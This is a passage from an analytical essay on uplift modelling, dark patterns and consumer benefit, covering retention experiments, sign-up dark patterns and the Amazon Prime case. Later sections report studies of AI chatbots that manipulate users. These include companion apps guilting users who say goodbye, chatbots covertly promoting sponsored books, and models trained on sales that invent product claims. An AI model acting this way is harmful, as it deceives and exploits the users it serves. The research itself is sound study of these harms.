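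Calls do not always backfire. *Target the Ego or Target the Group* describes a randomized trial with another telecommunications company, in which putting customers likely to leave on a call list reduced leaving by 1.9 percentage points from a baseline of 17.2%.

### Targeting by risk or by uplift

Companies usually aim retention offers at the customers most likely to leave. In *Retention Futility*, Ascarza (2018) used two field experiments to examine whether they should. In one, a membership organization in North America added a gift to some of its renewal notices. In the other, a mobile operator in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit for topping up.

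Ascarza estimated each customer's uplift with a random forest, similar to the causal forest in the student aid study. She then compared choosing whom to contact by predicted risk of leaving with choosing by predicted uplift. Choosing by uplift reduced the share of customers who left by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points more than choosing by risk did, according to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O'Dell Award for "Retention Futility"*. In some cases, contacting the customers at highest risk made more of them leave. Grewal explains in *Ascarza's "Retention Futility"* that these comparisons are simulations on data from the two experiments. Neither organization used the two rules side by side.

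In the South American data, erratic and steady spenders had similar risk but very different uplift. Among customers who got no call, 6.7% of erratic spenders left, compared with 6.1% of steady ones. A model predicting who leaves without a call would have given the two groups similar scores, although the call increased departures far more among the erratic spenders.

*Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (2025) describes a similar case, in which a company sent retention messages to customers with a low predicted chance of staying. In a randomized experiment, those with the very lowest scores reacted badly to the messages. An uplift model selected only 6.47% of customers for contact, far fewer than the old rule, and still improved retention by 2.35% in relative terms. In 2007, Stochastic Solutions reported on the mobile operator whose campaign raised the share of customers leaving from 9% to 10%.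 It estimated that the same campaign, aimed at the right 30% of customers, would have lowered that share by one percentage point.

At a conference for news publishers, Ascarza compared the problem to medicine. She said a doctor needs to know how a patient will respond to a treatment, and that knowing which patient is most likely to die is not useful (Palmer Jones, *Media companies are targeting the wrong readers with retention efforts*). The analogy works well for the statistics, but while a patient who responds to treatment is normally better off, a customer who stays because of a retention offer may not be.

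### Should companies let sleeping dogs lie?

According to Stochastic Solutions' *Better Retention Targeting With Uplift Modelling*, companies should "at all costs" avoid contacting sleeping dogs, the customers who stay only if left alone. Iyengar told Knowledge at Wharton that it is sometimes best to let sleeping dogs lie, and Ascarza has given the same advice. This is sound advice for keeping customers.

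Stochastic Solutions' *Customer Savability* describes an imaginary phone call in which a mobile operator offers a valued customer a free handset if he extends his contract. He had not realized that his contract was over, is delighted to hear it, and asks to cancel on the spot. Avoiding such calls would help the operator keep customers, but it is less obviously good for the customers, since this one wanted to know that his contract was over.

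The South American customers might have been in a similar position. Judging by their past use, all of them would have paid less on a different plan, and some presumably stayed on their plan because they hadn't noticed. If so, leaving them alone protects the company's revenue at their expense.

The researchers' figures for four subgroups allow a partial test. Each subgroup has about 2,565 customers, from the top or bottom fifth for variability and for spending on top-ups. The last column shows how much customers who got no call spent per month, on average, after the campaign, counting those who left as spending nothing.

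| Spending pattern | Left if not called | Left if called | Monthly spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, few top-ups | 8.8% | 8.1% | 63 dollars |
| Steady, many top-ups | 7.5% | 9.3% | 174 dollars |
| Erratic, few top-ups | 7.3% | 15.0% | 66 dollars |
| Erratic, many top-ups | 6.8% | 14.3% | 163 dollars |

A company that wanted to keep customers would call only the steady customers with few top-ups, the one group in which the call did not increase leaving. (The small decrease is well within chance.) But these customers had little to gain from the recommendation. Someone who spends 63 dollars a month saves nothing by moving to a 63-dollar plan, and under the one-third bonus assumed above, the 47-dollar plan would save her less than 3 dollars. Customers with many top-ups would typically save 8 dollars a month, but the company would not call them. So in this case, choosing whom to call by uplift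 in retention would tend to keep the advice from the people who could save the most.

A company that cares about profit has even less reason to give customers this advice. *Managing Churn to Maximize Profits* proposes ranking customers by how much contacting them would change both their chance of leaving and the company's later cash flows. By that measure, a customer who stays but pays 8 dollars less each month costs the company 8 dollars a month, unless she would otherwise have left.

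The same table counts against the idea that people left because the call revealed how much they were overpaying. Among erratic spenders, the call raised the share who left by about as much for those with few top-ups as for those with many, although those with few had less to save. The sums are also modest, since even 8 dollars is about 7% of the average customer's monthly spending, though the actual bonuses on the larger plans may have been more generous than the illustration assumes.

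### Were the people who left better off?

Nobody knows whether the customers who left saved money, because the company had no record of their spending afterward. The three companies offered similar plans at stable prices, and neither rival ran a special promotion during the experiment, so switching alone would not have lowered a customer's bill. She would have had to choose a more suitable plan at the new company or use her phone less. If all she wanted was a cheaper plan, she could have accepted the recommendation and also received 45 dollars of credit. A customer who moved to a similar small plan elsewhere went to some trouble and probably saved nothing.

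A customer who left may still have had good reasons, such as better coverage or service elsewhere. If benefit means getting what one chooses, the choice customers made after the call should count for more than the one they would have made without it, because the call gave them accurate information about their past use. It counts for less if they left because the call irritated them. The experiment also lasted only three months after the call, so some of these customers may have left only a little earlier than they would have anyway. If so, both their gain and the company's loss were small.

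Some evidence suggests that people do not want companies to profit from their inertia. Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026), in *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, offered over a million readers of a European newspaper a subscription that either renewed or ended automatically. Automatic renewal made money in the short term, because many subscribers did nothing. But it also reduced sign-ups by 35% and the total number of subscribers over 20 months by 23%. Most readers seem to have foreseen that they would forget to cancel, and many declined to subscribe for that reason. They would presumably not appreciate a company choosing not to remind them.

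Newspaper subscribers who forget to cancel may end up paying for something they no longer read. The phone customers, however, used their service so heavily that they kept buying more of it, so inertia cost them at most the difference in price between two plans or two companies.

The phone company also had legitimate reasons not to call. The recommended plans had higher fixed fees and would save money only if customers kept using their phones as much as before, which many didn't. Among customers who stayed, average spending fell by $4.40 a month in both groups, possibly because the researchers had selected people after three unusually expensive months. The recommendation could have been bad advice for someone whose use was falling, and a small plan lets her spend less in a month when money is short. Calls also cost money and interrupt people, and about 98.5% of the customers called did not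 accept the offer. Anyone could change plans at the end of any month without a call.

These are reasons not to make a sales call, but they don't justify keeping the information from customers. The company could print on each bill what the last three months would have cost on every plan, which would interrupt nobody and let customers judge their own future use. The comparison might also cause some customers to leave. An uplift model trained on retention would then recommend removing it from their bills, even if they had all found a cheaper plan.

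## Dark patterns in a sign-up screen and in companion chatbots

Dark patterns are designs that raise response rates by confusing, pressuring or obstructing people as they decide. The interface designer Harry Brignull coined the term in 2009. A typical example is a subscription that takes one click to start and a phone call to end. Dark patterns make refusing more difficult or embarrassing without changing the product or its price.

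### An identity-theft plan nobody had asked for

In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2019) ran what they describe as the first public test of how well dark patterns influence spending. They surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,963 American adults about privacy. After about ten minutes, a message told every participant that their answers showed heightened concern about privacy, and that the researchers had therefore signed them up for an identity-theft protection plan. It would be free for six months and then cost $2.99 or $8.99 a month. The plan didn't exist, but participants learned this only at the end, and until then they had reason to expect a bill unless they declined.

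The researchers randomly varied what it took to decline:

- The control group saw one screen with two buttons, "Accept" and "Decline".
- In the mild version, the first screen offered "Accept and continue (recommended)", already selected, and "Other options". People who chose the second then had to state that they did not want to protect their data or credit history. A last screen asked for their reason, suggested some unflattering ones (such as already having a bad credit rating) and gave them another chance to accept.
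- The aggressive version began with the same two screens. Three pages about the dangers of identity theft followed, each with a ten-second countdown before the participant could move on. The next screen asked whether they were sure they wanted to decline, and the possible answers were "Yes" and "No, cancel". Choosing "No, cancel" signed them up. Those who got past this question also had to give a reason.

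| Version | Accepted | Accepted, counting dropouts as refusals | Mood (1 = happy, 7 = annoyed) | Wrote an angry comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 11% | 11% | 3.0 | 6% |
| Mild | 26% | 25% | 3.1 | 6% |
| Aggressive | 42% | 37% | 3.9 | 13% |

The second column of acceptance rates is fairer, because 65 people quit the survey during the aggressive screens and gave up their payment, compared with 9 during the mild ones. A few points of the gap between 25% and 37% are probably chance, because 24% of the aggressive group accepted on the first screen and 19% of the mild group did, even though that screen was identical in both versions. The first screen accounted for most of the increase in acceptance. Relabeling two buttons and selecting one in advance nearly doubled the rate.

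The mild version made people slightly less willing to take part in a follow-up study, but it didn't noticeably affect their mood. The aggressive version annoyed only those who refused the plan. Those who accepted were in no worse a mood than people who accepted in the control group. A company that judged these screens by complaints would therefore hear mainly from people who had refused the plan and very little from those it was going to bill.

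### Why large uplift is a bad sign here

In this experiment, an uplift of 14 or 31 percentage points is evidence that the extra customers did not want the product, though it would delight most marketers.

In the control group, accepting and declining each took one click, so anyone who wanted the plan could easily get it. The extra people who accepted in the other groups would have declined the same plan at the same price if declining had been as easy. They are the persuadables, and their share of the group is at least as large as the uplift. In the mild version, at least (25.8 − 11.3) / 25.8, or 56%, of those who accepted would have declined on the control screen. In the aggressive version, at least 73% would have.

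Luguri and Strahilevitz use this arithmetic to propose that courts treat a dark pattern as unlawful if it more than doubles acceptance compared with a neutral design. Above that threshold, more than half of the resulting customers signed up because of the design, so it is more likely than not that any given customer did. Someone must still decide first that the design is a dark pattern, because an honest message about a useful product can also double sales.

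A preselected option can also benefit people. Employers who enroll workers in a pension unless they opt out rely on much the same inertia, and many of those workers are presumably glad of it later. But a worker without a pension has often just put off deciding, whereas the control group in this experiment had to click one button or the other, and 89% clicked "Decline". Their refusal is much better evidence of what they wanted than a worker's lack of a pension is.

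Three quarters of the aggressive group's acceptances came before the pages about identity theft appeared, so learning from those pages can't explain much of the uplift, though some people may have learned something from them and changed their minds for good reasons. The plan was fictional, and no one measured whether the extra customers would have been worse off with it. The evidence concerns the first standard of benefit, what people choose, and supports giving more weight to the choices made on the neutral screen.

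The University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* describes a follow-up study by Strahilevitz and three colleagues that leaves less doubt about what people wanted. The researchers built dark patterns into the privacy settings of a video-streaming site and told participants to protect their privacy as well as they could. Participants understood the task, but several common dark patterns still got them to give up private information.

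### Which patterns work, and does price matter?

The first experiment could not show which patterns were strongest, because it presented them in a fixed order and the people most easily swayed had already accepted by the later screens. A second study, which Strahilevitz describes in slides also titled *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, made that comparison possible by showing each of 3,777 adults a random selection of up to three patterns, again with an identity-theft plan.

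Hiding the price in small grey print, obstructing refusal and asking a trick question increased acceptance the most. Shaming language and claims about how many others had accepted increased it moderately. A warning that only three memberships were left and that the offer would expire in 60 seconds did not increase acceptance.

The trick question was whether participants would "prefer not to decline" the plan. Of those who saw it, 33.4% answered yes, which signed them up. When asked afterward, only half of them said they had accepted the plan. The other half had subscribed without knowing it. Their acceptances look like any others in a sales record, but they are not evidence of what these participants wanted.

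Price made surprisingly little difference. In the first study, participants accepted the $8.99 plan about as often as the $2.99 plan. In the second, 19.8% accepted at $8.99 a month and 17.3% at $38.99, a difference that could be due to chance. Strahilevitz concludes that dark patterns have a much larger effect than price. But the second study's plan came with a free month, and 74% of participants said they were at least somewhat likely to cancel when it ended, though Strahilevitz thinks far fewer would have actually done so. Someone who plans to cancel has little reason to care about the price, and loses nothing if she remembers to cancel. Many participants may also never have believed they would have to pay.

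Hiding the price and falsely warning of scarcity each also put people in a better mood than the control screen did. Two of the deceptive versions would therefore have scored higher than the honest one in a satisfaction survey right after sign-up.

Zac, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability*, tested whether the effects last until people have to pay. They asked 1,790 people in the United Kingdom to review the website of a fictitious investment product, then offered it to them for a minimum of 10 pounds. Everyone who accepted went to the same realistic payment page.

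| Version of the offer | Clicked to proceed | Chose an amount to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 48.8% | 7.9% |
| "Reject" button in pale grey | 70.5% | 15.1% |
| Two screens without a way to decline | 61.3% | 9.6% |
| Shaming language | 55.4% | 11.3% |

The grey button raised clicks by about 22 points and payments by about 7. The other two patterns had smaller effects on payment that were hard to distinguish from chance. Acceptance rates in experiments without a payment page, such as the identity-theft studies, probably overstate how many people would buy. They are more realistic for a seller that already has the customer's card number and can charge it after one click.

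### Are less educated people more susceptible?

Luguri and Strahilevitz report that less educated participants were more susceptible to dark patterns, especially mild ones. They conclude that mild dark patterns should be the main legal concern, because they sway vulnerable people without annoying them enough to cause a backlash.

The first experiment supports this only weakly. Less educated people accepted the plan significantly more often in both dark-pattern groups, though in the aggressive group the relationship disappeared once the researchers adjusted for income. In the control group the relationship was in the same direction and more than half as strong, but not statistically significant. The differences between the groups could easily be due to chance.

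The second study produced a clearer pattern:

| Education | Accepted without dark patterns | Accepted with dark patterns | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | 7.2% | 17.8% | 10.6 points |
| Some college | 16.3% | 22.2% | 5.9 points |
| Bachelor's degree or more | 17.8% | 22.0% | 4.2 points |

The least educated group accepted least often in both columns, yet had the largest uplift. A company would have put these people at the bottom of its list if it used a response model, but at the top if it used an uplift model. However, only one of the study's 20 combinations of wording and layout was free of dark patterns, so if the researchers spread participants evenly, each percentage in the first column comes from fewer than 100 people.

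Zac and colleagues expected to find a similar effect, but neither education nor income changed how much the dark patterns influenced people. Older participants were somewhat more susceptible to the grey button and the shaming language, and less so to the repeated screens. Zac and colleagues argue that the law should therefore protect all consumers, as the European Union's Digital Services Act does, rather than particular groups.

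Their result does not rule out an effect of education, though. They measured education on a six-step scale, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points of uplift per step in either direction, so differences as large as those in the table remain possible. The trial of student aid reminders had the same problem, since it was big enough to measure an average effect but too small to show whom the reminders worked on. Earlier surveys also disagree, and they mostly tested whether people could recognize dark patterns, not whether they could resist them. These designs worked on people at every level of education, so the case for banning them doesn't depend on whether education has an effect.

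### Companion apps that answer a goodbye

Companion apps offer chatbots that act as friends, romantic partners or fictional characters. Most earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so they profit when people keep talking. When a user says goodbye, the app can detect that they are about to leave and still has time to respond. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found that users said goodbye in 11% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chat records, and in more than half of the longest ones.

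De Freitas and colleagues collected 1,200 replies to farewells, 200 from each of six popular companion apps. In place of human users, the language model GPT-4o chatted with each companion for four exchanges, and the researchers then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones by tactic.

In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being and sold no premium extras at the time, produced no manipulative replies. Including it lowers the overall rate to 31%.

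Some of these replies may be less sinister than the label suggests. Several of the apps specialize in role-play, and some users may want a possessive character who grabs their arm. The farewells also came after exactly four exchanges, even if the companion had just asked a question, so it was sometimes natural for the companion to complain that the user was leaving without answering.

The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 people. Each participant chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, sent a farewell and got either a neutral goodbye or a manipulative reply. They could leave at once or keep talking for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 other people each read one of these replies and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using an app that sent it.

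| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Time stayed | Messages sent | Intent to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Curiosity hook ("I want to say one more thing") | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Restraint ("No, you're not going") | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer ("You're just going to leave?") | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
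| Leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Neediness ("Please don't leave, I need you!") | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

(Some replies in the audit used more than one tactic. Another 3% simply ignored the farewell.)

Every tactic kept people longer than a neutral goodbye did. De Freitas and colleagues report that the tactics increased engagement up to 14-fold, but that increase is in messages sent and is measured from a very low base, because most people who get a normal goodbye send nothing more. The curiosity hook added about 80 seconds and three or four messages. The experiment also required participants to say goodbye, which weakens the claim that the chatbot kept them after they wanted to leave. Many did want to leave, however. In 75% of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the participant repeated that they were leaving.

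### Enjoyment, curiosity or anger?

If people stayed because they were having a good time, the extra minutes would count as a benefit. The researchers therefore asked participants how they had felt right after the chatbot's reply. They checked whether each tactic made a feeling stronger, and whether people who felt it more strongly stayed longer.

Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained the extra time for any tactic. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the hook. The researchers read some of the continued chats in that group, and all of those participants had gone on out of curiosity, typically by asking what the chatbot wanted to say. Anger led people to write more messages and more words but not to stay significantly longer, which fits short replies telling the chatbot off. One participant answered the restraint message by asking, "Are you threatening me?" Others stayed out of courtesy.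 People replied politely in 43% of the conversations, and one suggested talking again after eight that evening.

This kind of analysis is only suggestive, because the researchers did not randomly assign the feelings. A second experiment, with 1,160 people, allows a simpler comparison. The hook again kept people talking, whether they had chatted for 5 minutes or 15. It raised average curiosity from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, but expected enjoyment was about 57 with or without it.

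The extra engagement therefore came with no measurable gain in enjoyment. This is weaker evidence against benefit than the identity-theft experiment produced, because nobody asked participants whether they were glad they had stayed, satisfying curiosity has some value, and 80 seconds is a small loss. The harm could be much larger for a lonely user who gets such a reply every night, but participants in these experiments had only one conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot.

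The ratings of intent to quit resemble the pattern of backlash in the identity-theft study. Restraint and neediness made people want to quit the app, criticize it and hold the company legally responsible. The curiosity hook had none of these effects, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. It was also the most effective tactic, so a company that tracked both engagement and complaints would choose it.

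De Freitas and colleagues do not know whether the companies wrote these replies into their apps or the chatbots learned them in training. The most common tactic in the audit, complaining that the user was leaving too soon, was one of the least effective, which hints that nobody had optimized the wording of farewells very carefully. Training on engagement could make the more effective tactics more common, and a model could also learn to use such tactics only on the users most likely to fall for them.

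### Testing assistants for dark patterns

Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, tested 14 general-purpose language models for dark patterns. They wrote 660 prompts meant to elicit six kinds of behavior, including sycophancy, posing as a person or a friend, favoring the developer's own products, and "sneaking", which means changing the meaning of a text that the user wants summarized or rephrased. Across all models, 48% of the answers contained the targeted behavior, from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Sneaking was the most common, at 79%, followed by attempts to foster a friendship with the user, at 77%. Sycophancy was the rarest, at 13%. Three of the tested models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) also judged all the answers, which risks favoritism, and Gemini was more lenient than the other two judges when Gemini models favored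 their own developer's products. The rates do not apply to ordinary use, because the prompts were designed to provoke bad behavior, and they are a poor guide to current assistants, because all 14 models date from 2024 or earlier. The benchmark also records only whether a behavior occurs, not whether it influences anyone, so it measures neither uplift nor benefit.

### The Amazon Prime case

In June 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon over Prime, a paid membership that renews automatically. The Commission alleged that Amazon had enrolled millions of people without their consent. At checkout, shoppers had trouble finding the option to buy without joining, and some of the buttons that completed a purchase did not make clear that they also started a membership. Amazon already had many of these customers' payment details, so they did not go through a separate payment page where they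 could have reconsidered.

Joining Amazon Prime took one or two clicks, while canceling online took at least six, over four pages with fifteen options. Amazon called the cancellation process "Iliad" internally, after Homer's epic about the long Trojan War. The company simplified the process in April 2023, shortly before the FTC's lawsuit. According to the complaint, Amazon executives had earlier slowed or rejected changes that would have made canceling easier, because those changes hurt revenue.

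In September 2025, a federal judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by collecting billing information before disclosing the terms of Prime membership. Amazon settled later that month, a few days into the trial, without admitting wrongdoing. It agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and refund $1.5 billion to customers. It also agreed to give shoppers a clear button for declining Prime and to make canceling as easy as joining.

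The settlement also required a way to identify the members who deserved refunds. Enrollment records alone were not enough, because they look the same for someone who wanted Prime and someone who joined by accident, so eligibility depended partly on usage. Customers who had joined through one of the disputed screens and used no more than three Prime benefits in a year qualified for an automatic refund of up to $51. Usage is a sensible but rough test of who gained from a membership, because someone who joined by accident may still have received many parcels with free shipping.

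## Sponsored products in chatbot conversations

The sign-up experiments measured how many people accepted a plan, but not what it was worth to them, because the plan didn't exist. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) came closer to measuring response and benefit in the same people. Participants chose an e-book through a search page or a chatbot that promoted certain titles, and then decided whether they would rather have the book or a dollar.

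### Choosing an e-book

The researchers recruited 2,012 American adults who read e-books at least one or two days a week. Each browsed a catalog of 5,495 popular Kindle titles, priced at $7.40 on average, and picked one to receive after the study. A program marked one book in five as sponsored, at random, without telling most participants. There were five versions of the shop:

- In the search version, sponsored books appeared at the top of each page of results.
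- In the chat version, a chatbot answered each request with five books, put the sponsored one first and described all five neutrally.
- In the persuasion version, the chatbot had instructions to talk people into the sponsored book.
- The labeled version added a warning beforehand that the chatbot would promote some products, and a "Sponsored" label on each of them.
- In the concealed version, the chatbot had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

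The chatbot ran on one of five leading language models of the time, three of them American (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro) and two Chinese (Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2). The researchers found no significant differences between them.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported any bias | Books they named that were sponsored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 24% |
| Chat | 26.8% | 10.7% | 38% |
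| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 80% |
| Labeled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 87% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 68% |

(The last column covers only people who reported bias.)

Because the program picked the sponsored books at random, a reader who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book 20% of the time, whatever her taste. Putting sponsored books first barely raised that rate. Telling the chatbot to sell them raised it by another 34 percentage points. By the calculation Luguri and Strahilevitz used for dark patterns, at least 56% of the people who chose a sponsored book in the persuasion version would have picked something else if the chatbot had stayed neutral.

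The concealed version shows a weakness in the proposed legal test, which a design fails if it more than doubles acceptance. Concealed persuasion raised the rate by only half compared with the neutral chatbot, so it would pass. Compared with the 20% expected by chance, it about doubled the rate. A court would have to decide which baseline to treat as the neutral design.

The label and the warning made little difference. The rate was 5.7 points lower with them, but the margin of error runs from 15 points lower to 4 points higher, so they may still have a useful effect. The researchers ran the labeled and concealed versions in February 2026 and the other three in January, so comparisons between the two rounds are slightly less reliable than comparisons within one.

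### What people noticed

Fewer than one in four participants in the persuasion version reported any bias. In the concealed version, 14.6% did, a share not statistically distinguishable from that in the search version. People who reported bias in the search version were mostly guessing which books it favored, while those who noticed the persuasion usually knew which book the chatbot was promoting.

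Only 40% of the labeled group reported bias, which is odd because the researchers had told all of them about the promotion in advance. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people saw the label as a fact about the book and did not connect it with the chatbot's arguments.

The chatbot's arguments were seldom false. The researchers had three language models classify the descriptions, and the models flagged demonstrably false praise only about 3 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for others. Far more often, the chatbot praised the sponsored book at length, explained why it suited this particular reader, and gave each of the other four a flat sentence or a warning. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average. Conversations in which the chatbot attached caveats to the other books were the most likely to end with a sponsored choice. This is only a correlation,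 because the chatbot chose which tactics to use in each conversation.

Unless a message informs people, the choices they make after seeing it are not a better guide to what benefits them than the choices they make without it. Here the chatbot's enthusiasm carried no information about which of the five books was best, because the book it promoted was chosen at random. Readers also learned less about the other four than they would have from a neutral chatbot. If benefit is judged by what people choose, the choices made with the neutral chatbot deserve more weight, and readers whom the sales talk diverted presumably lost something. Their loss may have been very small, since all five books came from a list of popular titles and were the closest matches to the reader's request.

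### The book or a dollar

After choosing a book, each participant could keep it or take a one-dollar bonus instead. The researchers then told participants the experiment's purpose and which books had been sponsored, and let them decide again.

| Version | Kept the book | Kept it after the debriefing | Keepers who switched to cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 33.1% | 31.8% | 8% |
| Chat | 30.3% | 27.0% | 11% |
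| Persuasion | 37.6% | 32.4% | 17% |
| Labeled persuasion | 38.8% | 33.8% | 15% |
| Concealed persuasion | 38.2% | 33.0% | 16% |

The differences in the first column are not statistically significant, though people who had used a persuasive chatbot kept their books slightly more often. The debriefing lowered the rate by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion versions and by 3 points with the neutral chatbot. With search, the rate fell by 1 point, which is well within chance.

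Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of "genuine conviction". They reason that if the chatbot had merely pushed people into books they didn't want, those people would have readily taken the dollar. Other results are consistent with this. Across all versions, participants were about equally confident that the book suited them and equally likely to say they would read it within a month. They enjoyed shopping with any of the chatbots more than using the search page.

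The case that the sales talk was harmless is stronger than it first appears. About a third of the persuasion group had been diverted from another book, so a sharp fall in value among them would have lowered the whole group's average. The margin of error for the persuasion group's keep rate runs from 1.8 points below the neutral chatbot group's rate to 16.5 points above it. Even at the bottom of that range, the keep rate among diverted readers would have fallen by only about 5 points, assuming the sales talk did not affect how often the others kept their books. After participants were told what the chatbot had been doing, the persuasion group still kept its books at least as often as the groups that had received no sales talk.

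### What a dollar cannot detect

The dollar test compares the book with a dollar, but the steering replaced one book with another. This is a different problem, and a larger sample wouldn't solve it.

Suppose a reader would value her own pick at $1.80 and the sponsored book at $1.10. Steering costs her 70 cents, but she would keep either book rather than take the dollar. Another reader would value the two books at 90 cents and 10 cents. Steering costs him 80 cents, but he would take the dollar over either book. The test registers a loss only when one book is worth more than a dollar to the reader and the other less. The debriefing doesn't fix this. It told readers which books the chatbot had favored but not what it had left out about the others, so they still could not tell what they had missed.

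The first keep-or-cash decision also came soon after the sales talk. Praise that persuades a reader to pick a book can raise what she thinks it is worth for the next ten minutes, so the keep rate may partly measure the same persuasion again. The debriefing brought the rates back toward those of the search group, which fits this explanation but also fits simple annoyance. Even people who had talked to the neutral chatbot gave up their books more often after learning the study's purpose, and people who had seen "Sponsored" labels throughout reacted as strongly as people who hadn't.

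In every version, about two thirds of participants took the dollar instead of a book, although the books cost $7.40 on average and people had rated their chance of reading them soon at more than 4 out of 5. In a pilot with a two-dollar bonus, almost everyone took the cash. Some may have doubted that a book would arrive. None did, because of a logistical problem that the researchers discovered only afterward, and those who had kept their books received the retail price instead. If participants' choices reflect what the books were worth to them, steering someone from one book to another can hardly have cost her more than two dollars.

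So the harm in this experiment was probably small, and the design nearly guaranteed that. Nobody paid for a book, the alternatives were similar, and the program picked sponsors at random, whereas real sponsors include companies that advertise because their product is overpriced. An uplift of 34 points in sales of unsuitable loans would do more harm. Researchers could test benefit more directly by offering readers a swap after the debriefing, with equally full descriptions of the other four books, or by asking them a month later what they had read.

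Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, built a simulation in which the loss is visible. A shopping assistant asks a simulated customer one question, and a separate program that doesn't know who the sponsor is recommends one of two products based on the answer. In one example, headphones A and B have equal battery life, but B is more comfortable and A is much better on a third feature. The assistant, which is promoting B, asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A customer who cares mostly about the third feature truthfully answers "comfort" and gets B, though A would have suited her far better. Another customer, who does care most about comfort, gives the same answer and is well served. Their conversations are identical, so nobody reading the transcripts could tell which customer lost out.

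Across 40 test cases, slanted questions raised the share of sponsored choices from 40% to 70%. They left customers worse off in 12 cases and better off in none. But Li had told the assistant to leave out the competitor's strong point. When the assistant knew only that the platform would profit from one product and that it should stay helpful, it changed no choices. Li also made up the numbers for the customers' preferences, so the exercise shows that choices and transcripts can hide a loss, but not how often they do.

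### Training on simulated sales

The e-book chatbots persuaded people because the researchers told them to. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) examines what happens when a model learns from what sells and nobody asks it to be dishonest. (Moloch is a nickname for competition that leaves everyone worse off.) El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, and instructed them to stay true to the product description.

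The basic method, rejection fine-tuning, works like this:

1. The model writes two pitches for the same product, with some reasoning before each.
2. Twenty simulated customers read both pitches, write down their thoughts and choose one. Each customer is the language model GPT-4o mini playing a character from a short biography.
3. The program keeps the pitch that most customers chose and discards the other.
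4. It then trains the model to make the winning pitches, and the reasoning that led to them, more probable.

A second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what the customers thought of each pitch. Their comments are meant to show which parts of a pitch worked, not just which pitch they chose.

El and Zou's best-known result is that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure comes from contests on 1,024 new products, in which the trained Llama model's pitches competed with the original model's. The trained model won 56.3% of the time, 6.3 points more than an even split. Customers had to buy one of two items, so the figure measures a seller's share of sales, not whether anyone bought more.

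The second figure is a relative increase in the share of deceptive pitches, from 2.28% to 2.60%, or from about 23 pitches to about 27. It also comes from the other training method, text feedback, whose gain in sales was 5.9 points. Under rejection fine-tuning, the method that produced the 6.3 figure, the share of deceptive pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.41%.

Four extra flagged pitches are weak evidence. The researchers used GPT-4o, a larger language model, to flag pitches, and ran it three times. In two runs it flagged exactly the same share of pitches from the trained model as from the original, so the whole 14% comes from the other run.

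Other results in the study are more persuasive. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated customers defined by age, sex, education, income and type of area instead of by a biography. After training with text feedback, the Llama model's pitches won 57.1% of contests, and the flagged share rose from 2.44% to 3.58%. Every run on the trained model had a higher flagged share than every run on the original. The share rose in all eight combinations of model, training method and audience, although most increases were small and some may be due to chance.

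However, the flagged claims were not always responsible for sales. With the first set of customers, Qwen's sales improved by half a point at most, but its flagged share rose from 0.9% to between 1.3% and 1.4%. This kind of training may make a model's language more promotional in general, with invented details as a side effect. In one example, the original Llama or Qwen pitch for a watch case did not mention the material. After rejection fine-tuning, the model described the case as made from "high-quality materials". After text feedback, it described the case as silicone, which was not in the product description.

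### Why simulated buyers are easy to fool

A simulated customer in this study only reads two pitches and chooses between them. It never receives the watch case, so it can't discover that the case isn't silicone. It also doesn't return anything, leave an angry review or avoid the seller next time. The training setup therefore doesn't penalize the seller for a false claim that appeals to customers. El and Zou point out that real people can draw on outside knowledge and penalize invented claims, which might reduce the problem.

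GPT-4o mini simulated the customers, and language models tend to favor text that resembles their own writing, so some of the improvement could also come from matching its style. El and Zou therefore tested the trained Llama model on 38 people, who saw pairs of pitches for 49 products and picked the one that would make them more likely to buy. Like the simulated customers, they didn't buy or receive anything. The participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, close to the result with simulated customers. The statistical test overstates the certainty because it treats all 925 choices as independent, though each person made about two dozen of them. Still, the gain does seem to carry over to people reading sales copy.

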